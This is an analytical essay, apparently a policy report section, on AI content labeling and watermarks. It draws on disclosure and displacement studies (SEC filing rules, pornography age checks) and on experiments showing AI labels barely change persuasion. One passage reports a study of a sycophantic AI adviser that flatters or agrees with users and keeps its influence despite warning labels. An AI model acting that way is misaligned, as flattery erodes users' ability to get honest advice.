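A disclosure can also help people who never read it, if someone else does. A journalist may find an abusive term in a contract and embarrass the company into dropping it for every customer. Orts adds that compiling a disclosure can lead a company to review its own conduct, and that a false one gives regulators and investors grounds to sue. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, technology companies' reports on government demands for data are most useful to nonprofits, journalists and academics, while a notice sent to an individual user helps that user find a lawyer.

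Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that such intermediaries need mandates. They argue that watchdog groups can get information without mandates, often rely on their own tests and customers' experiences, and may produce advice that is no easier to use than the original disclosure. The software study partly supports them. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular websites likely to discuss licence terms, and in 148,552 browsing sessions they found only three shoppers who had looked at licence information there. This is good evidence that few shoppers seek out an intermediary before buying. But it doesn't cover cases where a news story leads a company to change its terms for everyone, or where software acts without the user having to ask.

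Machine-readable marks depend on intermediaries much more than visible labels do. A visible label may do some good even if journalists and regulators ignore it, but nobody learns anything from a watermark until someone runs a detector. If no platform, newsroom or regulator checks for marks, readers will know no more than before, even if every AI company complies with a marking rule.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections are also weaker here. Watchdogs cannot reliably identify AI text that has no watermark, so a marking rule gives them evidence they could not get otherwise. The accumulation problem does not apply to detectors either, because they can check the millionth picture as thoroughly as the first.

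The same problem arises if a platform shows users a label for every mark it finds. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a standard warning box for contracts that sellers may use only for terms that are worse than consumers expect. Likewise, a platform could label an invented photograph of a flood and leave an AI-corrected holiday photo unlabeled. But creators who lose viewers because of a label would have reason to appeal. Zarsky (2022), in *Serious Notice*, warns that if software turned privacy policies into simple ratings, successful ratings could lead to many appeals and then grade inflation.

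P3P, a web standard published in 2002, let websites describe their privacy practices in machine-readable code, and Internet Explorer used a short version of that code to decide which cookies to block. *Token Attempt* (Leon et al., 2010) examined the code on 33,139 websites and found errors on 11,176 of them. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid code, which circulated as a way to stop the browser from blocking their cookies.

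The browser could read what a website declared but could not check whether it was true. A watermark detector has an advantage because it examines the content itself. But it usually needs the provider's secret key, so a newsroom or regulator can check for the mark only if the provider shares the key or runs the detector for them.

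## Stock disclosure and age checks that moved people to other venues

People who ignore a licence or a warning sign stay where they are, but a more burdensome rule can drive them elsewhere. Researchers have measured this effect in the markets for small-company shares and online pornography.

### Companies that left for the Pink Sheets

Shares in many small American companies trade through brokers instead of on a stock exchange. In the 1990s, brokers posted prices for these "over-the-counter" shares mainly on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system under the National Association of Securities Dealers, and in the Pink Sheets, a private service that required less of companies.

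Before 1999, smaller companies could have their shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board without filing financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A new rule then required every company on the Board to file current reports with the SEC or with its banking or insurance regulator. According to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004), a company that failed to file would lose its place on the Board, but brokers could still quote its shares elsewhere, such as on the Pink Sheets. The rule took effect in stages over 12 months, ending in June 2000.

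Bushee and Leuz (2005) found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* that 76 percent of the companies that had not been filing, more than 2,600 in all, moved to the Pink Sheets.

The companies that left lost market value, and their shares became less liquid, meaning harder to sell quickly at a good price. They left anyway, so their managers presumably expected filing to cost even more. A tiny company would have had to pay accountants and lawyers, and to publish figures that it might have preferred to keep from competitors. Leaving also took no effort, because a company that did nothing was removed automatically.

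The companies that stayed had mixed results. The rule required nothing new of those that had already been filing, yet their share prices rose around the key announcements and their shares became permanently easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz see this as a sign that disclosure by some companies can benefit others, perhaps because the Bulletin Board had a better reputation once the companies that didn't file had left. That explanation depends on whether the small NASDAQ companies they used for comparison were a fair match.

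Companies that started filing to stay also became easier to trade, but their share prices fell around the rule change. Investors apparently thought filing would cost these companies more than it was worth.

A later study supports the idea that moving had real disadvantages for companies. *The Twilight Zone* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that stocks on the Pink Sheets have lower liquidity and a higher risk of a price crash than those on the Bulletin Board, and that stocks on the even less regulated Grey Market do worse still on both measures. The researchers attribute this to weaker disclosure requirements. Riskier companies may also choose the venues with the fewest requirements, which would produce the same pattern, but evidence from companies that changed venue further supports the researchers' explanation.

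People disagreed about which companies would leave. The SEC expected those with something to hide to withdraw rather than disclose it, according to *Smaller Public Companies Post Sarbanes-Oxley* (2005). But Jack Norberg, who ran a brokerage specializing in thinly traded stocks, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *NASD to Begin Delisting Certain Bulletin Board Stocks* that fraudulent companies would do whatever it took to keep their listings. The 76 percent figure doesn't show who was right, because it combines secretive companies with honest ones that couldn't afford the paperwork.

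People who use a watermarked chatbot have no forms to fill in and no accountant to pay, so their main remaining reason to leave is to hide their AI use. The share of users who want to hide it could be far below 76 percent.

But displacement may do more harm in AI than it did in the stock market. Investors could see that a company's shares were on the Pink Sheets and treat that as a warning, while a teacher reading an essay written by a chatbot that doesn't label its output has no such warning.

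The SEC eventually made it harder for companies to avoid disclosure by moving to other venues. Rule 15c2-11 already required brokers to review certain information about a company before quoting its shares, but exceptions let them quote many companies that published nothing current. In a statement on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), the SEC's chairman described brokers as gatekeepers and argued that technology now allowed investors to get information sooner. Changes to the rule removed the exceptions in 2021. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *The Penny Stock Graveyard*, companies without current public information went to the Expert Market, a restricted system whose prices the public doesn't see.

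The Pink Sheets remained open to companies that made no disclosures for about two decades after the Bulletin Board closed to them. The SEC could change this by regulating the brokers these companies all needed, instead of pursuing thousands of tiny companies. A regulator trying to keep users from moving to unlabeled AI tools would have to find a similar gatekeeper, such as a platform or an app store.

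### Searches for Pornhub and its rival

On January 1, 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with more than a third adult content to check that visitors were adults. Sites could ask for government identification or use a commercial age-checking service, and those that didn't comply risked fines of up to $5,000 a day. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

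The two largest pornography sites responded differently to the state age-check laws. Pornhub introduced age checks in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from nearly every other state that passed a law. XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and kept admitting everyone.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used this difference to measure displacement. They took data from Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity from 0 to 100, where 100 is its busiest week. They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened in a state without the law, based on states that had no such law but whose searches had previously followed a similar path. The gap between the estimate and the actual searches is the apparent effect of the law.

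Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 percent and searches for "VPN" rose by 23.6 percent. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a person's internet connection through another place, so someone in Texas can appear to be in Colorado. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same estimates.

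The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, which limited their ability to choose a convenient result, though they departed from the plan in some details. They also reran the analysis with different start dates, statistical methods and groups of states, producing 800 estimates for each search term. About 98 percent of the estimates for Pornhub showed searches falling, while 99 percent of those for XVideos and 81 percent of those for VPNs showed searches rising. All the exceptions came from analyses that used the date the law passed instead of the date it took effect. In Texas, where a legal challenge delayed the law, searches for Pornhub fell only after the law was back in force and the site had left the state.

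For most states, the study measures what happens when a popular site disappears. Louisiana is the exception, because Pornhub stayed open there and checked ages. The state's system shared with the site only whether a visitor was an adult. Even so, searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points on Google's scale, close to the average of 34 points for all the states. Searches for XVideos rose by 24 points, compared with an average of 28. Searches for VPNs jumped and then faded, and the increase may have been due to chance.

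One state is limited evidence, but the Louisiana result suggests that a fairly private check can deter almost as many people as a complete block. Visitors may not have known how the check worked, or may not have trusted it. Some probably didn't want the extra step when XVideos let them in immediately.

### How many people actually switched

Searches for Pornhub fell 51 percent and searches for XVideos rose 48.1 percent, but Pornhub had started with about three times as many, so XVideos gained far fewer searches than Pornhub lost. If people made 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before the law, Pornhub would lose 153 and XVideos would gain 48, which would put XVideos just ahead, 148 to 147. Only about 31 percent of the lost searches would reappear at XVideos. The total for the two sites would fall by 105, or roughly two-thirds of Pornhub's loss, which is also what Lang and colleagues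 estimate.

The search data can't show what happened to the other 105. Some people may have watched less pornography. Others may have moved to smaller sites, since Pornhub and XVideos together have only about 40 percent of the market, or used a VPN to reach Pornhub. A VPN can also make Google count a search in the wrong state, which would exaggerate the fall in the user's home state. Searches for the general term "porn" rose by 4.3 percent, but the cause could be either more interest in pornography or more people looking for a replacement site.

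Searches also differ from visits. Someone who goes to a site every day probably has a bookmark, while someone trying XVideos for the first time is more likely to search for it, so its gain in searches may overstate its gain in visits. Searches may also understate Pornhub's loss, because companies that complied with the laws have reported losing 80 percent or more of their traffic. Lang and colleagues found that searches for both sites closely followed visits between 2020 and 2025, but they used worldwide figures, which don't show whether the two moved together in a state where a new law had just taken effect.

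The researchers conclude that total use probably fell. That is plausible, but searches for two sites can't confirm it. Google Trends also doesn't record age, so the study can't show whether the laws kept out children, adults or both.

### Britain after July 2025

Britain has better data on visits. Its Online Safety Act required pornography sites that carry users' uploads to introduce strict age checks from July 25, 2025. The Guardian's *UK traffic to popular porn sites slumps after age checks introduced* (2025) gives figures from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. Daily visits to Pornhub fell 47 percent, from 3.6 million on the day before the checks to 1.9 million on August 8. Visits to XVideos also fell 47 percent, and those to xHamster fell 39 percent.

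XVideos gained searches in American states by staying open to everyone, but in Britain it lost the same share of visits as Pornhub. This suggests that its American gains came from avoiding the rule, not from a general shift in taste toward the site.

According to The Independent, VPN use in Britain rose from about 650,000 daily users before the checks to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November. About two-thirds of the increase had disappeared within roughly three months. If each of the 750,000 extra users at the peak had visited Pornhub once a day, they would account for less than half of the 1.7 million missing visits. This estimate is rough, because some people visit more than once a day and many use a VPN for other reasons.

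Many people accepted the checks. Between July and December 2025, users completed 69 million age checks on 32 services, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. These figures come from *Online Safety*, the law firm RPC's summary of findings by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The total includes checks on social media, and one person may have completed several.

Others went to sites that broke the rules. Six months after the checks began, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, polled 1,397 people in Britain who use pornography. The foundation reported in *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* that 45 percent of them had visited a site that didn't comply with the law. This is weak evidence of displacement, because some may have used those sites before the law, and many may still use sites with checks as well.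 The poll also suggests that the noncompliant sites were worse. Among people who had visited them, 39 percent had watched something that made them uncomfortable, and 40 percent had seen something that put them off returning to the site.

Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that a year after the checks began, some sites still had none, and some of these had gained traffic after their competitors complied. This matches the pattern in the American searches but doesn't show how much of the lost traffic went to these sites.

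The effect on children may have been different. Lewis Silkin reports that 8 percent of the children in an Ofcom study tried to reach a pornography service, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. Their visits were often very short, which suggests that the checks stopped them. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argued that age checks might restrict adults more than minors, because minors are especially good at using VPNs. The British findings count somewhat against this. But the study took place after the checks began, so it can't show how many children would have visited these sites without them.

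### What made people move

The age-check figures probably overstate how many people would leave an AI provider over an invisible AI mark. An age check blocks people until they show their face or an identity document, and in most of the American states Pornhub didn't give them that option. An invisible mark doesn't block access or require users to do anything.

The conditions behind the movement are a better guide to AI than the movement's size. Both cases had four main conditions to some degree: a close substitute, easy switching, a private reason to avoid the rule, and weak enforcement against holdouts. In the switching condition given earlier, a close substitute lowers Q, the quality a user gives up, and a private reason raises L, the harm the rule does to the user. Enforcement determines whether the substitute can stay outside the rule. Because all four conditions were present in both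 cases, we can't tell exactly how much each one mattered.

XVideos was a very close substitute for Pornhub, with a similar design and no age check. There were many others too. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services. The Pink Sheets were a poorer substitute for the Bulletin Board, yet most of the affected companies still moved there. A worse substitute can still attract people if following the rule is burdensome enough. An invisible watermark is a small burden for most people, so they could stay with a watermarked chatbot even if it is only modestly better than an unmarked one.

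Switching sites was also easy. A visitor could go from Pornhub to XVideos by typing a different address. DESIblitz reports that X and Reddit didn't have a similar fall in British traffic when they added age checks for adult content. This may be because leaving a social network means leaving behind an account, followers and conversations. Many users may also never have seen a check, since RPC describes social media services that ask for one only when a user tries to open adult material. A chatbot is harder to leave than a pornography site but easier to leave than a social network, because a regular user may have saved conversations and custom settings.

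People had different private reasons for avoiding the two rules. Someone watching pornography may not want a company to have a record connecting their name to it, and a company's managers may not want investors to see its accounts. With AI, people such as students who fear detectors have the strongest private reason to avoid labels.

XVideos stayed open without age checks in every state that Lang and colleagues studied, and they expected American states to have trouble enforcing fines against its Czech operator. In the UK, Ofcom had opened only 23 investigations by July 2026 in a market of some 20,000 services, although a regulator doesn't need to investigate every site if it can reach the popular ones.

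Weak enforcement also makes compliance more expensive for the services that comply. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* found that the checks themselves were not prohibitively expensive, but that many pornography services, especially those that depend on advertising to large audiences, lost revenue because their traffic fell significantly. A site that ignores the rule can gain some of those visitors, and it stands to gain more as more of its rivals comply. AI companies would face the same incentive if enough of their customers objected to a watermark. The evidence on whether ChatGPT and Claude users object comes later.

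## What readers do when content carries an AI label

In 2024, a team based mainly at Stanford University asked 1,601 Americans to read a short AI-written message about one of four policies, such as colleges paying student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

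*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured readers' support for a policy before and after they read a message about it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. Labeled messages were 0.11 points more persuasive than messages with no stated author, a difference well within chance. The confidence interval runs from 1.73 points less persuasive to 1.96 points more, so the label might have removed up to 18 percent of a message's effect, but a larger reduction is unlikely.

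Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent thought AI had written the message, compared with 31 percent of those who were shown no author. But the label had no significant effect on participants' views of the policy, their judgment of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

Trusting labeled content less, resisting its argument and declining to share it are therefore separate outcomes, and a reader can notice the label without doing any of them.

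### Wanting labels and noticing them

The Dais' *human or ai* reports that 82 percent of Canadian residents surveyed in 2024 wanted platforms to label synthetic media and deepfakes. But people who want labels may still overlook them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held focus groups with 18 people from Europe and the United States, and many had never noticed the AI labels on platforms that already used them.

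The Stanford participants could hardly miss the label, because it introduced the only message they had to read. Labels on social media are often much smaller. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner below a picture. Some respondents said they hadn't noticed it at first, even though they were looking at a single post.

Survey experiments may overstate a label's effect in a real feed, where people may be less likely to notice it. Researchers usually average the effect over everyone who was shown the label, including people who missed it. If 90 percent of people notice a label in a survey and 30 percent notice it while scrolling, the average effect in the feed would be about a third as large, assuming that people who notice the label react the same way in both settings.

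### A small loss of trust, even when the content is true

When people notice an AI label, they usually trust the content a little less. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, Americans rated 16 news headlines, half of them true and half written by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered their accuracy ratings and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "False" label.

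The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. It also lowered ratings when researchers deliberately put it on human-written headlines, so a mistaken label can harm an honest journalist.

Many of these experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may know more about AI than most people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income in the style of the BBC's website. Half of them saw a line at the end naming ChatGPT as the author. The label reduced perceived accuracy by 4.1 percent of the scale and interest in the policy by 3.2 percent.

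The loss of trust was much smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Part of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliarity, and that part could fade. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half the respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology.

A general loss of trust doesn't help people tell true from false. In a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made pictures. When a false claim came with an AI picture, people rejected it 84.9 percent of the time if the picture was labeled and 82.1 percent if it wasn't. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones.

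Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. Their average score fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where zero means guessing. That is roughly a fall from 59 to 58 percent correct for an unbiased reader who sees equal numbers of true and false claims. The drop is only just statistically significant, but if the labels had encouraged people to think harder about each claim, scores should have risen. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true.

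*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI pictures also reduced belief in political news posts, even when the claims were true. This is a problem for a charity that illustrates an accurate report with an AI picture to protect someone's identity.

The effect may be worse for science posts. The Debrief describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which an AI label could make misinformation more credible while reducing trust in correct information. The reason isn't obvious, and Altay and Gilardi found no such reversal for news headlines. The result needs replication before a regulator relies on it.

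Warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people, have a similar drawback. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which general warnings made viewers more skeptical of genuine videos as well as deepfakes, because viewers couldn't reliably tell them apart. A label on a particular video can be more precise, but only if whoever applies it has correctly identified the video as fake.

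### Less trust doesn't mean less influence

The AI label may have had unusually little effect on the Stanford messages because they relied on facts and expert evidence and covered topics on which few people had strong views. The label also described the author as an expert AI model trained in US policy, which could have reassured some readers. A plain "AI-generated" label on an emotional appeal might have a larger effect.

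The label did seem to matter to older participants, who found messages labeled as coming from an AI expert 3.13 points less persuasive than the same messages labeled as coming from a human expert. That result is barely statistically significant. A labeling law also wouldn't usually add a "human expert" label to everything else, so the comparison with unlabeled messages is more relevant to policy.

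Wang and colleagues found the same split between trust and persuasion in Britain. Readers thought the labeled article was less accurate, but their support for universal basic income didn't change significantly.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. However, readers may still be influenced by an argument they rate as weak. Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of political messages don't necessarily match how much the messages change people's minds, so they measured opinions before and after people read them.

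The evidence for a penalty in conversations is mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a study of 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and colleagues cite conversational studies in which labels made no significant difference.

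*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people received advice from a sycophantic AI, meaning one that tends to flatter users or agree with them. A notice identifying the adviser as an AI had no detectable effect. A warning about sycophancy made people trust the system slightly less and say they were less likely to return, but it had little effect on how much the advice influenced them.

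If an AI label barely weakens a political message, a campaign group loses little by complying and has little reason to look for an unlabeled provider. But such a label also does little to protect voters from manipulation, even if every campaign complies. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the same experiment, recommends that governments also consider media literacy education and measures to reduce the spread of AI content.

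### Sharing depends on more than belief

In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on social media posts. Every post contained an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. An "AI-Generated" label made people less likely to believe the post, but it had no significant effect on whether they said they would share, like or comment on it.

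One explanation is that people share things for reasons other than accuracy. Someone may send a friend a picture of the pope in a ski jacket because it's funny, and an AI label doesn't make it less funny.

AI labels may slightly reduce sharing. In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, people were slightly less willing to share headlines with an AI label, but the drop was not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed sharing alone. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had a larger sample, did find a reduction in willingness to share.

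These results all rely on what people said they would do. In a real feed, people also see how popular a post is and what others have written about it. Four Australian marketing and journalism researchers report in UniSC's *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory* that people become more susceptible to misinformation when a post starts to go viral or attracts supportive comments. They think these signals could outweigh a label.

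### "Made with AI" and "misleading"

The wording of a label explains some of the differences between studies. Readers who see "Made with AI" learn how the content was produced but must still decide whether to trust it. A label such as "Misleading" describes a harm, so it gives them a reason to reject the content and perhaps to worry about looking foolish for sharing it.

In their first experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues compared several labels on the same posts. The "AI-Generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of belief among those who saw no label. The "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, or to about the 39th percentile. The "Manipulated" and "False" labels also made people less willing to share the posts, but the "AI-Generated" label did not.

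Their second experiment combined the two kinds of wording in one label, which stated that AI had generated the picture and that it could mislead people. This label reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The combined effect was, if anything, slightly smaller than the sum of the two statements' separate effects.

In a German experiment, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*) found that the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. But the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so both groups learned how the picture had been made. The experiment didn't measure sharing, where Wittenberg and colleagues found the clearer difference.

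People also read more into "AI-generated" than the words justify, apparently assuming that a labeled article had no human author. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read a definition of the label first. The label had no significant effect when the definition said that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. When the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings by about as much as it did with no definition.

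A newspaper that uses AI to tidy its prose could therefore lose readers' trust for something it hasn't done. In *Beyond AI-Generated Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that watermark-based labels reduce a complex creative process to a misleading choice between human and machine, and don't show whether the content is true. They would prefer creators to explain how they worked.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of detailed news disclosures that covered AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers checked sources more often, one of the few helpful changes in behavior in this research. But they also reported less trust and subscribed less, even though they had said they preferred the detail. A publisher concerned about revenue would probably choose a shorter label. On social media, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025)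 found that more detailed labels on AI pictures seemed more transparent to users but didn't change their engagement.

Harm labels, which mark content as misleading, seem better suited to fighting misinformation than process labels, which mark it as AI-generated. But harm labels are much harder to require of an AI company. A provider can mark every picture its system produces without knowing how it will be used, but someone has to see the caption and check the claim to judge whether a picture is misleading. Mandatory AI labels are therefore usually process labels, even when lawmakers hope they will reduce a harm.

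### What people infer from a missing label

Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand studied warnings on false news headlines. Some readers may think that a headline without a warning has passed a fact-check when nobody has checked it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings in the first experiment lowered the perceived accuracy of flagged headlines by 0.032 and raised the perceived accuracy of unflagged ones by 0.011, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. More prominent warnings in a second experiment increased both effects, and the rise was still about a third as large as the fall.

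AI labels could lead to the same reasoning and produce the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for it by showing 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and half with genuine photographs. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, and a control group saw none. The labels lowered belief in the labeled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the unlabeled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

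Some of that increase was an improvement, because belief in genuine photographs rose by 0.024. Belief in unlabeled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which could be due to chance. The study was too small to establish that the two increases differ, but it gives no clear evidence that labels made people more likely to believe unlabeled AI pictures.

We can use these figures to estimate what share of AI pictures must be labeled for labeling to do more good than harm. If a label lowers belief in an AI picture by 0.091, and belief in each unlabeled AI picture rises by 0.019, labeling reduces total belief in AI pictures once it covers more than 17 percent of them. But unlabeled pictures may be more dangerous, because people who want to deceive avoid labels. If each unlabeled picture does five times as much harm as a labeled one, labels must cover more than 51 percent. Both estimates assume that the effects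 don't change with the share of pictures labeled.

Other studies disagree about how strong the implied authenticity effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found a total effect close to zero for political pictures. They attribute this to two opposing reactions. Labels made people think that unlabeled AI pictures were more authentic, but also reminded them to be suspicious of pictures in general.

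The effect may also help misinformation that involves no AI. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels on AI pictures made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. For example, someone might post a real photograph of an old protest and claim the protest happened yesterday. Some viewers might take the lack of an AI label as support for the claim, and better watermarks would not prevent this because the photograph is correctly unlabeled.

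Explaining the labeling policy to readers may not remove the implied truth effect, in which they assume that a headline with no label has passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect persists even after such an explanation. Adding a "Verified" label to some true headlines is more promising. When Pennycook and colleagues did this, readers had less reason to assume that unlabeled headlines had been checked, and the effect disappeared.

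The equivalent for pictures would be a label for authentic photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos when their C2PA metadata supports it. But as with other provenance records, a missing label would mean little unless most genuine photographs had one.

### How often an unlabeled item is AI-made

How much a reader should infer from a missing label depends on M, the marked share of AI output introduced earlier. Suppose that AI makes half of all content, that platforms turn every surviving mark into a visible label, and that no human-made content gets a label by mistake. The chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made is then

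(1 − M)/(2 − M).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, people made 500 and AI made 500. If M, the share of AI items that platforms label, is 0.68, platforms label 340 AI items and miss 160. Those 160 are 24 percent of the 660 unlabeled items. If M is 0.3, 350 of the 850 unlabeled items are AI-made, or 41 percent.

The result also depends on how much of the content is AI-made. With M still at 0.68, an unlabeled item has about a 3 percent chance of being AI-made if AI produces 10 percent of all content, and a 56 percent chance if it produces 80 percent. A missing label can therefore be good evidence of human work on a local club's page but poor evidence on a site full of AI pictures.

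In the original example, an item would have a 50 percent chance of being AI-made if there were no labels. Readers are therefore right to see an unlabeled item as more likely to be human-made once labels exist, but they would be wrong to treat the chance of AI as zero.

The experiments suggest that most people don't take a missing label as proof that AI wasn't involved. In the German study, AI had made or altered half of the pictures and half of those had labels, so the chance that an unlabeled picture involved AI fell from 50 to 33 percent. Belief in the unlabeled pictures rose by only about two points on a 100-point scale, though we shouldn't expect the numbers to match exactly, because the participants didn't know these proportions and could look for visual flaws.

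Many people suspect that unlabeled content may be AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked people who had seen only correct labels whether some AI pictures had been unlabeled, and 67 percent said yes, although the question may have encouraged that answer. In the Stanford study, only 39 percent of people who were shown no author assumed that a human had written the message.

These habits could change. Most of the experiments lasted a few minutes, but someone who sees accurate labels every day for a year may come to rely on them. The Australian researchers warn that people who get used to labels may assume that unlabeled content is real, which would help those who never disclose their use of AI.

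A missing label is also much weaker evidence of honesty than of human authorship. In the earlier example, deceivers produce 2 percent of AI output, and 29 percent of their output ends up marked. Of the 1,000 items, 10 are therefore AI deceptions, and about 7 of those have no label. An unlabeled item is half as likely to be AI-made as an item was before labeling, but the share of AI deceptions barely changes, from 1 percent of all items to about 1.1 percent of the roughly 660 unlabeled ones.

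## Creators who must declare AI use on social platforms

YouTube, Meta and TikTok all ask creators to declare realistic AI content, and each uses software to find some of what creators leave out.

YouTube's rule depends on whether a viewer could mistake the content for something real. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, a creator has to declare a fake tornado approaching a real city but not a unicorn ride through a fantasy world. Creators also have to declare AI music, but they don't have to declare a script from a chatbot or a voiceover in a clone of their own voice.

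In May 2026 YouTube began adding AI labels itself when a creator hasn't said whether a video uses AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that creators can override most of these labels, but can't remove one if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or carries C2PA metadata showing that it was entirely AI-generated.

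Meta requires creators to put an AI label on photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not on still images. Meta labels an image only if its systems find a signal of AI use in the file, and it puts the label in a menu if AI only edited the image. An estate agent who posts a photograph with AI-generated furniture on Instagram therefore does not have to declare it.

TikTok requires labels on all kinds of realistic AI content. It also adds its own watermark to content from its AI tools and to uploads with C2PA metadata, so that it can still recognize the content after someone edits or reposts it, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). Since November 2026, anyone can upload a picture or video to a public checking tool, but the tool recognizes only content from TikTok's own AI features, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok adds new AI transparency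 and parental controls* (2026).

In January 2026, X, Reddit and Bluesky did not require creators to disclose AI use, according to Wu and colleagues. A creator who dislikes Instagram's rule could move to one of them, but most of the creator's followers would stay behind. It is much easier to stay and leave the disclosure box unticked, so concealment is probably a bigger problem on social platforms than creators leaving.

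### How much AI content gets a label

By November 2025 TikTok had labeled more than 1.3 billion videos. We can't tell from that number how many it missed, so outsiders have tested its labeling by posting AI content of their own.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labeled 169 of 516 test posts, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, labeling 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

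Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved. The generators were partly at fault. Meta, for instance, didn't seem to be attaching C2PA metadata to images from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

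YouTube has since introduced automatic detection, so its rate may now be higher. But the test used generators from companies that had promised to mark their output, and platforms probably catch a smaller share of content from tools that leave no mark.

AI Forensics, a European research group, looked at ordinary posts instead of test posts. About half of the AI imagery in its TikTok search results had a label. On Instagram, 23 percent did, but that was only three of 13 posts. TikTok creators often put their disclosure in a long list of hashtags, where viewers may not see it.

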